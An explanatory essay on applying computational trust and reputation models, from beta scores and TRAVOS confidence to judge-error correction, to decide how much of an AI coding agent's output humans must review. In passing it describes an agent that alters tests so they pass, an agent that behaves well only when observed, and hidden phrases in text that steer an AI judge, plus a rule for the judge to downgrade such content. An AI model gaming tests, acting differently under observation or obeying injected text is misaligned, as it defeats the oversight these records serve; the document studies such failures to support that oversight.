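# Using computational trust and reputation models to decide how far to rely on an AI system

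## Trust models and the oversight problem they might help with

A computational trust model turns evidence about a party's past behaviour into a number, which someone then uses to decide whether to rely on that party. Since the 1990s, researchers have built many such models for online markets, where buyers choose among sellers they have never met, and for multi-agent systems, where programs acting for different owners choose which other programs to deal with. Anyone who oversees an AI system faces a similar choice, because the system soon produces more work than people can check.

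In software, AI can already produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before they merge into the product. Over the study, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to about 21%. Both early and late in the study, a human approved roughly half of the pull requests without commenting. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though many defects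 never lead to a reversal. He, Agarwal and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may merge without a human reader, but they leave open how to divide scarce human attention across AI output.

The company is unusually AI-friendly, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public repositories for AI research, humans reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The developer survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that having a second AI review the code removes the burden. Using one would also raise the same question about the reviewing AI.

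Suppose a team's AI coding agent submits 300 changes a week, and reviewers can read only 100 of them carefully. The team needs a rule for the other 200, and the agent's record is the obvious basis for one. Say reviewers have read 40 of its past changes to the test suite and found 38 acceptable, and 40 of its changes to the payments code and found 30 acceptable. Even these crude success rates, 0.95 and 0.75, suggest that reviewers should focus on the payments code.

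### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The team in this example is the overseer, meaning the person, organisation or AI that decides how far to rely on a system and how much of its work to check. Any reviewer, human or automated, whose verdict enters the record is a rater. The 0.95 is a trust score, which is one overseer's estimate of the probability that a given system will do a given kind of task acceptably. If fifty companies pooled their reviewers' reports on the same agent, the agent's reputation would be whatever the team could infer from the pool.

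Trustworthiness is a fact about the system, here the actual rate at which its changes to the test suite are acceptable, whether or not anyone knows that rate. Trust is the overseer's attitude or estimate. Reliance is an act, such as merging a change unread. The three do not always match. If the true rate is 0.80, a team that stops reading changes because it gave the system a trust score of 0.95 relies on it too much, even if the team kept honest records. Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability on the task warrants.

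The literature often uses "trust" for both an estimate of how reliable something is and the decision to rely on it. Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2007) calls the first "reliability trust" and the second "decision trust", and gives the example of an old, worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would climb down in a real fire, because staying inside is then more dangerous, even though the estimate of the rope's strength is the same. A trust score of 0.95 is therefore not enough by itself to decide whether to rely on an AI system, since it may justify merging a spelling correction unread and still be far too low for a change to the payments code.

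People can also rely on a system without forming any estimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and suggests that such review can become habitual. Anthropic was making the case for replacing manual approval, and most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not show that users were careless, but it does show that an approval reveals little about what the approver believed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026), a summary of another Anthropic study, reports that experienced users approve fewer steps one by one but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong.

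### Where the models come from

Trust models usually start from a definition that the sociologist Diego Gambetta gave in the late 1980s, which treats trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that another agent will perform some action. The truster forms this estimate before being able to monitor the action, or without ever being able to, and the action affects the truster's own choices. The monitoring condition fits oversight well, since an overseer wants the estimate for work that nobody will read.

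Gambetta did not turn the definition into a working procedure. Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), aimed to formalise trust simply enough to build it into an artificial agent. Marsh distinguished an agent's general disposition to trust, its trust in a particular other agent, and its trust in that agent in a particular situation. The agent cooperates when situational trust exceeds a threshold that depends on factors such as risk and competence. Marsh tried the scheme on simple simulated agents and acknowledged a weakness of using numbers, which is that the same value may represent different levels of trust in different agents, making it awkward for agents to exchange values.

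Online auctions supplied the data that the theory lacked. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes how eBay buyers and sellers rated each other +1 or −1 and the site added up the ratings. This method was crude because a seller with 800 good ratings and 200 bad ones scores 600 and beats a seller with 500 good ratings and no bad ones. The total also omits disappointed buyers who leave no rating, which distorts it further.

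Much of the work of the following decade tried to do better. REGRET, which Ramchurn and colleagues surveyed, let an agent rate delivery and price separately on a scale from −1 to +1, gave recent ratings more weight, and combined the agent's own experience with the opinions of its group. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) lists other systems that still serve as reference points. The beta reputation system (2002) uses the beta distribution to update an estimate of reliability from counts of good and bad outcomes. EigenTrust (2003) merges many local scores into one global score by a method similar to Google's ranking of web pages. TRAVOS (2006) adds a measure of confidence to its estimate of a partner's reliability. Jøsang complained in 2007 that researchers usually designed their systems from scratch instead of building on one another's proposals.

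### Judging by the record or by the reasons

All of these models belong to what could be called the statistical family, which turns outcomes into an estimate. A rival family, the socio-cognitive one, began with the Italian researchers Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who thought the estimate left out most of what matters. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) describes trust as a set of beliefs about the other party. The main ones are that the party is competent to do the task and that it will actually do it. For a party with a mind, the second belief means that it is willing and will not change its intention partway through. Castelfranchi and Falcone remark that a father worried about the young man walking his daughter home asks about the man's character rather than the probability of an assault.

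They do end up with a number. Their degree of trust is a product of three strengths of belief, each between 0 and 1:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × will do

"Opportunity" covers outside conditions, and "will do" is itself the product of intention and persistence. The formula assumes that the components are independent of each other. Suppose two coding agents face no outside obstacles. One has an ability of 0.60 and a "will do" of 0.95, and the other has an ability of 0.95 and a "will do" of 0.60. Both products are 0.57, and an overseer might never be able to tell the agents apart from a record of accepted and rejected changes. Yet they need different remedies. The less able agent needs easier tasks or better documentation. The more able one can write the correct fix but often does something else, such as altering the test so that it passes, and making it more capable would not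 help. This is Castelfranchi and Falcone's best argument, and it does not depend on whether a language model has intentions. Their scheme allows for trusted parties without minds, and the overseer need only believe that such parties will actually do what is needed.

The component figures are hard to obtain. Ramchurn and colleagues object that the socio-cognitive approach assumes knowledge of the other party's motives, and they suggest using records of past dealings to supply the beliefs. More than twenty years later, the division between the two approaches is much the same. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical models, which work from records, as well suited to structured or predictable settings but poor at capturing context and intention. It describes socio-cognitive models as richer in theory but hard to put into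 practice at scale. An overseer of an AI system has plenty of outcomes but very little reliable knowledge of why the system produced them, which favours starting with the statistical models. The socio-cognitive models still give the overseer a reason to record how a task failed as well as that it failed.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also note that too much trust leads to delegating to an incompetent party and failing to control it. Too little trust leads to lost opportunities, and to so many checks that they waste time and get in the way of the work.

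### Why interest has returned

For some years these models interested mostly specialists. Interest has revived because AI agents now delegate tasks to one another, and a person or system has to choose which agent receives each task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make trust and reputation the foundation of large-scale delegation and expect delegators to spend fewer resources monitoring agents they trust more. They use "trust" slightly inconsistently, to mean both the delegator's degree of belief in the other party and the threshold that party must meet. An overseer should keep these separate, because the degree of belief depends on the evidence and the threshold depends on the stakes.

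Several designs borrow directly from older trust and reputation models. *Σ-Mem* (2026), which records how reliable each member of a team of language-model agents has been, presents itself as a successor to TRAVOS and REGRET. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adds explicit trust estimates to negotiations among language models. Other papers doubt that the older methods suit AI agents. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) objects to the single overall score inherited from online marketplaces and file-sharing networks, because an agent good at one skill may be poor at another. *AgentReputation* (2026) points out that the basic mechanisms predate strategic AI agents, and calls for records that distinguish a superficial automated check from a rigorous expert review.

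A record is in any case only one thing to go on. Hu and Rong compare six bases on which one agent may trust another. With an illustration of each for a coding agent, they are:

| Basis | What the overseer goes on | Illustration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Signed credentials | A security auditor's certificate | May outlast the behaviour it vouches for |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | A published list of its skills | Nobody has verified it |
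| Proof | Cryptographic or formal evidence of what the agent did | A signed log showing that the tests ran | Costly, and silent on whether the action was desirable |
| Stake | Collateral that misconduct forfeits | A bond that the vendor loses after an outage | Works after the harm, and only if someone detects the fault |
| Reputation | Past outcomes and other parties' feedback | Acceptance rates at other companies | Slow to build and open to false reports |
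| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | No access to the live database | Makes the agent less useful, and barriers can leak |

Computational trust models serve the reputation basis, if reputation includes an overseer's own history with a system. They are the natural candidate for the reviewing team's problem because they use a long run of outcomes to estimate how a system will do on the next task of the same kind. Among the other bases, a brief or a claim provides a starting point when a system has no record, and a constraint limits the damage when the estimate is wrong.

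Hu and Rong rank reputation low. They would let it influence which agent gets a task and how often someone samples its work for extra checks, but they would never let a good reputation exempt an agent from a core safeguard, and for high-impact actions they want proof and stake. They base this ranking on a comparison of designs, not an experiment. Even under their ranking, reputation would have a substantial role here, because deciding how often to sample an agent's work is very close to what the reviewing team needs.

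### What a record-based score takes for granted

Any score computed from a record makes three assumptions.

**The future resembles the past.** Relying on a track record assumes that the next task is like the recorded ones and that the same system will do it. Hu and Rong warn that hostile instructions hidden in an input can make an agent with a good reputation depart from its usual conduct. The system can also be replaced without the record showing it. Three new frontier models came out during the period that He and colleagues studied, and the company's logs did not record which model a developer was using. A success rate for the coding tool would therefore have combined the work of several systems.

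**Raters report outcomes truthfully.** This assumption can fail because raters lie, and sellers and their rivals have long had motives to do so. An honest report can also mislead. An approval without comment may mean that the reviewer read the change and found it sound, or that the reviewer was rushing through a long queue. He and colleagues observe that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become lenient or automated.

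**The party acts the same whoever is watching.** Ramchurn and colleagues noted in 2004 that an agent that knows how others rate it can adapt its behaviour to look trustworthy, and Hu and Rong describe an AI agent that behaves well under observation to gain a reputation and then betrays it. The reviewing team's scores are based only on changes that somebody read, but the team wants to apply them to changes that nobody will read. If the agent can tell which changes will be read, 38 good outcomes out of 40 may provide very little evidence about the other 200 changes a week.

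## Recording outcomes: which model, which task, and who judges

The reviewing team got its score of 0.95 for the test suite by dividing 38 by 40. Someone first had to decide what counted as one outcome, which changes belonged together, which system had written them and whose verdict to accept. Depending on those decisions, the same month of work can produce very different scores, and better arithmetic afterwards can correct only some of the resulting errors.

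### What counts as one outcome

An overseer can record an outcome for each action an agent takes, for each finished task, or for a whole month of deployment. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a shared service where AI agents look up a tool or another agent before using it and post a rating afterwards, often for a single call. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores finished cases to find out whether a company can deploy an agent on a particular kind of work.

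A score for one unit does not convert easily into a score for another. If an agent gets 99% of its actions right and a task takes 60 actions, only about 55% of tasks will be free of mistakes (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55), assuming that mistakes are independent. The share of acceptable tasks could still be much higher, since agents often notice a failed command and try again. The team's agent submits about 1,300 changes a month. If its only failure in a month is a change that deletes a customer database, its success rate for that month is 99.9% when the team scores each change, but 0% when it scores the month as a whole. Monthly scores can reflect slow damage, such as code that gets steadily harder to maintain. But there are only twelve of them a year, and the vendor will probably replace the model before there are enough to learn from.

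The best unit to score is usually the one the overseer makes decisions about. The team decides change by change what to merge unread, so it should score changes and keep a separate log of serious incidents. It should also record how much help the agent had. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the coding agents its researchers use, found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. If a reviewer repaired a change before merging it, counting it as the agent's success would inflate a score used to decide what to merge unread.

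A plain count of good and bad outcomes also treats a typo and a deleted database alike. Cairn's raters instead grade each interaction from 1.0 (flawless) to 0.0 (harmful). Grades help with small faults, but averaging them can still hide a disaster, because no grade can go below zero however severe the damage. An agent with 99 flawless changes and one deleted database averages 0.99, which is higher than the 0.90 average of an agent with a minor style flaw in every change, graded 0.9 each time.

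The overseer could record losses instead. Suppose agent A makes 100 typos in 1,000 changes, each costing $20 to fix, and agent B makes one mistake in 1,000 changes, costing $200,000. B has the better success rate, 0.999 against 0.900, but loses an average of $200 per change against A's $2. The weakness of this method is that B's average depends on one event, and the next 1,000 changes might include no such mistakes or two of them.

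Chatrath and colleagues treat success and severity separately. For each case they take several measurements, such as whether the answer was right and whether the evidence supported it, and use a rule fixed in advance to classify the case as a success or a failure. Where severe failures matter, an overseer can add a limit on tail risk, for example on the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. A coding team could more simply keep two scores, one for changes with no fault at all and one for changes with no serious fault. It should grade each mistake by what it would have done if nothing had stopped it, so an attempted deletion is graded as a deletion even if a permission setting blocked it.

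### One record for each kind of task

OpenAI published a sequel in November, *Research acceleration* (2026), and its figures suggest that a single overall score can mask large differences between tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs trained models and serves them to users.

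An overseer who pooled equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks would get 52%, and anyone relying on that figure would check the monitoring too much and the serving code far too little. If researchers shifted their requests so that 80% were for monitoring, the pooled figure would rise to 68% even if the agent had not changed. OpenAI raised a similar concern about its estimate for tasks of two to four hours, which rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise does not by itself show that the agents improved.

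*AgentReputation* proposes a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, as judged by automated tests. A newer agent has completed only 50 debugging tasks, at 88%, but also 30 security audits at 85%, all judged by expert reviewers. A single pooled score would probably favour the first agent for a security audit. Separate cards would favour the newer agent, because the debugging record is ignored. Nobody has tested the scheme, and ignoring the debugging record completely is probably too strict, since skill at one kind of programming must be some evidence of skill at another.

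Narrower classes each collect fewer outcomes. The team reads 100 changes a week, so with twenty classes each would get about five new outcomes a week, though statistical methods can let related classes share evidence. It makes sense to split a class only when the two halves differ in how often the agent fails or in how serious a failure is. The team should also assign the class before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise someone may file a botched simple fix under "difficult refactoring", and the record for simple fixes will look better than it should.

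### Which system earned the record

A record has to identify the system it covers, and "the coding agent" is too vague. The agent's behaviour depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tools, and the provider that runs the model. Any of these can change while the name stays the same. When a vendor announces an update, the team can close the old record and open a new one. Unannounced changes are harder to handle because most users reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns text without showing what produced it.

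The clearest evidence of deception comes from unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer does not sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested three of them in depth. Of 24 endpoints (a model as sold by one service), 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen prompts with the answers that known models give. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through the official API, but only about 37% through the resellers. A trust score based on results from the official API would have been badly wrong for a hospital buying the same model name from one of these resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is probabilistic and that their results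 cover only the three services they tested.

A provider could also swap models for only some requests, which would be harder to detect. If the advertised model succeeds 95% of the time and a cheaper one that handles a tenth of requests succeeds 70% of the time, overall success falls only to 92.5%. Few records are long enough to reveal a drop that small. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a direct test for partial swaps. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the claimed model and measures how improbable each API response is under that copy. Honest providers choose different settings, which shift these scores across the whole batch, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the responses whose scores are still unusual and compares that count with the one expected from an honest provider's settings.

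An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. Across 26 endpoints that the study treated as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test did worst when the substitute was an older model of the same family and size, served from the developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, it never detected this substitute when it answered 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered 25%. The method needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

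Besides these limits, *API-TAIL* deliberately ignores changes in sampling settings and default system prompts, because an honest provider may make them. An overseer needs to detect these changes too, since a new system prompt may change how often the agent succeeds, so a test that reacts to any change is more useful. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token (a word or piece of one) and tracks the probabilities that the model assigns to it. The test can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many APIs do not reveal those probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. A slight change to the model then visibly alters how often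 each token appears. The study tried this method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

When a change detector signals that the system has changed, the team should stop adding outcomes to the old record, but the signal doesn't show whether the new system is better or worse. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a stronger guarantee, in which the model runs inside a sealed area of a processor that can certify what it is running. Providers would have to adopt the hardware, and customers can only ask them to. Until then, each entry in the record should include the model version, a copy of the system prompt, the list of tools and the name of the provider.

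### Who decides whether the work was good

The verdict can come from a program, a person or another AI system. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, ranks formal proof checkers first and executable tests next, with human judgment and a model's opinion in the bottom band. *AgentReputation* ranks expert adversarial review above automated tests. Both orders are defensible. A program gives the same verdict every time, but it checks only what someone thought to write into it. An expert can notice what the tests left out, but may be tired or disagree with other experts.

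METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much automated tests and human reviewers can disagree. It asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among them. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that broke something else or did not fix the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so current agents may do better.

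The maintainers were imperfect judges too. When METR gave them human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Part of the disagreement may come from the setup, since the issues were old and the reviewers could not run the usual automated checks. Still, a team that treats every human rejection as proof of bad work will score its agent too harshly.

Tests also err in both directions. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct solutions because they required details that the task description never mentioned. Others covered so little that incomplete fixes passed.

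AI judges are attractive because they are cheap enough to grade everything. Cairn can have a small model rate each tool call from the call itself and an excerpt of the result, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which of its researchers' tasks had succeeded. But the judge reads text that the rated party may have written, and Chard and colleagues note that short phrases hidden in such text can steer it. They therefore instruct their judge to give the lowest grade to any content written to give it instructions.

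### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An overseer who knows how often a judge errs can correct the score. Let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of good work that the judge passes and *f* the share of bad work that it passes. The observed pass rate *q* is then:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Take an agent whose work is good 90% of the time and a judge that passes 95% of good work and 30% of bad work. The observed rate is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885. That looks close enough to ignore, but only because the two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel at this success rate. With the same judge and other agents, they do not:

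| True success rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.944 |
| 0.90 | 0.885 |
| 0.75 | 0.788 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 |

The judge makes the best agent look worse than it is and the worst agents look better, which is dangerous when the score decides what goes unread. Rearranging the equation removes the distortion:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here (0.885 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.90. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, to help doctors estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. METR's allowance for inconsistent maintainers is a special case of this correction. It divides the agents' acceptance rate by 0.68, which is the same as setting *s* to 0.68 and assuming that maintainers never accept bad work.

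In practice, the hard part is estimating *f*. Suppose an expert carefully rereads 100 of the agent's changes and finds ten bad ones, three of which the judge had passed. The estimate of *f* is 0.30, but with only ten bad cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.65. The corrected success rate would be 0.93 at the low end and 0.78 at the high end, a much wider range than the gap the team set out to correct. The team can collect more bad cases by planting faulty changes, if the planted faults resemble the agent's real ones. It also has to re-estimate *f* from time to time, because a better agent may make subtler mistakes that the judge passes more often.

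The formula corrects the average, but each verdict remains as uncertain as before. Out of 1,000 changes, this judge would reject 115, including 45 good ones.

### Estimating the judges' accuracy without an answer key

Sometimes no expert verdict is available, or experts disagree. Dawid and Skene, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), showed how to estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several judges. Their example was a group of anaesthetists assessing how fit patients were for surgery. For work that is either good or bad, the method goes like this:

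1. Guess the probability that each item is good, for instance from the share of judges who passed it.
2. Treating those probabilities as correct, estimate the overall success rate and each judge's *s* and *f*.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is good, giving more weight to the judges who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

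The third step can overturn a majority. In a hypothetical example, 75% of changes to the payments code are good, and three judges read one of them. Ana (*s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.30) and Ben (*s* = 0.80, *f* = 0.40) pass it, and Chloe (*s* = 0.98, *f* = 0.05) rejects it. The chance of these verdicts is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.0152 if the change is good and 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.114 if it is bad. After weighting by the 75% and 25% starting chances, the probability that the change is good is about 0.29, despite the two votes in its favour, because Chloe rarely rejects good work and her rejection is therefore strong evidence that the change is bad.

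The method requires at least three judges. With two, there are five unknowns (the success rate and two error rates per judge), but the four possible combinations of verdicts provide only three independent frequencies. With three, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which is just enough. The judges must also be mostly better than chance, and their mistakes must be independent given the true quality of the item. Independence is the main concern with AI judges, which may share errors and so look accurate because they agree.

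### Missing verdicts and late ones

The classifier could not determine the outcome of some tasks, and OpenAI's September figures leave those tasks out. If 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 75%. The true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and it will be close to 75% only if the uncertain tasks succeeded about as often as the rest.

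*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) found that the median eBay seller had a 100% positive rating, so the rating barely separated good sellers from bad. Some disappointed buyers left no rating, so Nosko and Tadelis divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including unrated ones. The median on this measure was about 67%, and scores varied much more between sellers. In an experiment, they moved sellers who scored well on it higher in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to come back to eBay.

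The same calculation is easy to do for AI agents. Suppose two agents each have 90 thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, but one has completed 110 tasks and the other 180. Both have a 99% positive rating, but if the total includes tasks that got no feedback, they score 82% and 50%. Whether the second agent is worse depends on why its users were silent. eBay buyers often kept quiet to avoid trouble with a seller, whereas someone using a coding agent may say nothing because the code worked and they carried on. The team can find out by having someone check a random sample of the silent cases.

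Other verdicts come later, such as when developers reverse a merged change. A reversal is more informative than a quick approval because it usually means the developers found a real problem. But reversals take time, so a new model's reversal rate is misleadingly low at first. If developers eventually reverse 4% of changes, and half of those reversals happen within two weeks, a model introduced two weeks ago will show a reversal rate of at most 2% even if it is no better than its predecessor. A fair comparison uses changes of the same age, for example by measuring the share reversed within 14 days of merging. *AgentReputation* gives each entry a field for later disputes and reversals, so the team can revise an old verdict without erasing it.

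## Computing a trust score and its uncertainty

The simplest score for a class of tasks is the share of recorded outcomes that were good, which is how the reviewing team got 0.95 for the test suite. This works badly on short records. An agent with one success and no failures scores 1.00 and outranks an agent with 499 successes and one failure, and neither score reflects how much evidence it is based on. Many trust models address both problems by treating the agent's true success rate as unknown and calculating how likely each possible value is.

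### From counts to a score

Call the true success rate *p*. Before seeing any outcomes, the overseer needs a prior, meaning an assumption about how likely each value of *p* is. The usual choice is the uniform prior, which makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Reviewers then record *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones. If outcomes are independent of each other, an agent with success rate *p* produces that particular sequence with probability:

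p^r × (1 − p)^s

By Bayes' theorem, the updated belief in each value of *p* is proportional to the prior multiplied by this probability. The uniform prior is flat, so the updated curve has the same shape as the expression above. That curve is a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which gives:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

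The mean is a natural score because it equals the probability that the next outcome will be good. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) built a rating system for online commerce on this formula in *The Beta Reputation System*.

An agent with 48 good outcomes and 2 bad ones scores 49/52 = 0.942, slightly below its raw success rate of 0.960. The uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An agent with no record scores 0.5, and a single success raises it only to 0.67. The shift towards 0.5 gets smaller as outcomes accumulate, so 480 successes and 20 failures score 0.958. The team's figures of 0.95 and 0.75, each from 40 changes, become 0.93 and 0.74.

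The uniform prior is mostly a convenience, since few people believe that a commercial coding agent is as likely to succeed 10% of the time as 90%. A better-informed prior matters most for a system with little or no record, but even the uniform prior protects against overreaction. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), a system in which a language-model agent maintains a library of skills, uses the beta mean instead of the raw success rate. It retires a skill for poor results only when this estimate is below 0.45 and the failure count, including the prior's contribution, has reached four.

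### The same score with different certainty

An agent with 7 successes and 1 failure scores 8/10 = 0.80, and an agent with 79 successes and 19 failures scores 80/100, also 0.80. With 95% probability, the first agent's true success rate lies between 0.52 and 0.97, and the second's between 0.72 and 0.87. An overseer who sees only the score cannot tell that one more failure would lower the first agent's score to 0.73 but the second's only to 0.79.

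*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) therefore attaches a confidence value to each score. This is the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin of the score, calculated as the area under the beta curve over that range. With a margin of 0.10, confidence is 0.58 for the record of 7 and 1, and 0.99 for the record of 79 and 19. When confidence falls below a set minimum, a TRAVOS agent asks others for their experience. The reviewing team could also read more changes.

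Jøsang had earlier proposed a different way of showing how much is unknown, which belongs to a calculus called subjective logic. It splits the overseer's opinion into three parts that add up to 1:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The score equals belief plus half the uncertainty. An agent with no record has an uncertainty of 1 and a score of 0.5, because the overseer knows nothing about it. An agent with 49 successes and 49 failures also scores 0.5, but its uncertainty is only 0.02, so the overseer knows that it is mediocre.

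| Record | Score | 95% range for the true rate | TRAVOS confidence (margin 0.10) | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 good, 1 bad | 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 |
| 79 good, 19 bad | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 |
| 48 good, 2 bad | 0.94 | 0.87 to 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92, 0.04, 0.04 |

The two measures can disagree because Jøsang's uncertainty depends only on the number of outcomes, while TRAVOS confidence also depends on the success rate. The same number of outcomes gives a more precise estimate of a rate near 0 or 1 than of one near 0.5. A record of 49 successes and 49 failures has the same uncertainty, 0.02, as a record of 96 successes and 2 failures. With a margin of 0.05, however, TRAVOS confidence is about 0.68 for the first record and 0.99 for the second.

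For an overseer, the probability that the true rate exceeds the level the task requires is more useful than either measure, and it can be calculated from the same beta curve. TRAVOS confidence treats an agent that is better than its score the same as one that is worse, but only overestimating an agent leads to bad changes going through unread. For the agent with 48 successes and 2 failures, the probability that the true rate exceeds 0.90 is about 0.90, but the probability that it exceeds 0.95 is only 0.47.

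### Graded outcomes

Reviewers often want to record more than good or bad. Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, extend the method to any number of grades by replacing the beta distribution with its many-valued relative, the Dirichlet distribution. With *k* grades, and with no reason to expect one grade more than another, the estimated probability that the next outcome will receive a particular grade is:

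(number of outcomes with that grade + 2/k) / (total outcomes + 2)

Suppose reviewers find 6 changes clean, 1 with a minor fault and 1 with a serious fault. The probability that the next change is clean is (6 + 2/3)/10 = 0.67, and each kind of fault has a probability of 0.17.

Keeping the grades separate preserves information that an average loses. Jøsang and Haller compare a service that receives ten middling ratings on a five-point scale with one that receives five of the lowest and five of the highest. Both average 0.5 when the ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The Dirichlet formula gives the first service a 0.87 probability that its next rating will be middling, and the second a 0.45 probability that its next rating will be the lowest. If these were coding agents, the first would need routine corrections, while someone would have to find out which half of the second's work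 was bad.

The formula spreads a total prior weight of 2 over all the grades, however many there are. A flat prior over 100 grades would need a weight of 100, and an outcome that had occurred 100 times out of 100 would then get a probability of only about a half. The smaller weight avoids this, but it makes the estimate for a grade that has not yet occurred depend on how many grades the overseer chose, and for rare disasters that choice can matter more than the record. After 100 clean changes, the estimated probability of a serious fault is 0.65% with three grades and 0.39% with five, although the evidence about serious faults is the same.

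### Forgetting old outcomes

The beta model assumes a constant success rate, but agents change, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome. An outcome from *n* steps ago then has a weight of λ^n. At λ = 0.95, an outcome loses half its weight after about 14 newer ones.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, show how strongly exponential decay affects the score. After five successes, the ordinary beta model gives 0.86 and a model with decay factor λ = 0.5 gives 0.75. If the next outcome is a failure, the ordinary score falls to 0.75, while the score with decay falls just below 0.50, which means the agent is judged about as likely to fail as to succeed.

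Forgetting also puts a ceiling on the score. The total weight of an endless record is the sum of a geometric series:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.95, a record never counts for more than 20 outcomes, however long it is, so an agent that never fails scores at most 21/22, or 0.955. If the team merged changes unread only when the score reached 0.97, no agent could qualify. This ceiling is easy to overlook because a perfect agent's score stops rising without any error in the calculation.

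| Forgetting factor | Greatest weight of the record | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.3 outcomes | 0.813 |
| 0.90 | 10 outcomes | 0.917 |
| 0.95 | 20 outcomes | 0.955 |
| 0.99 | 100 outcomes | 0.990 |

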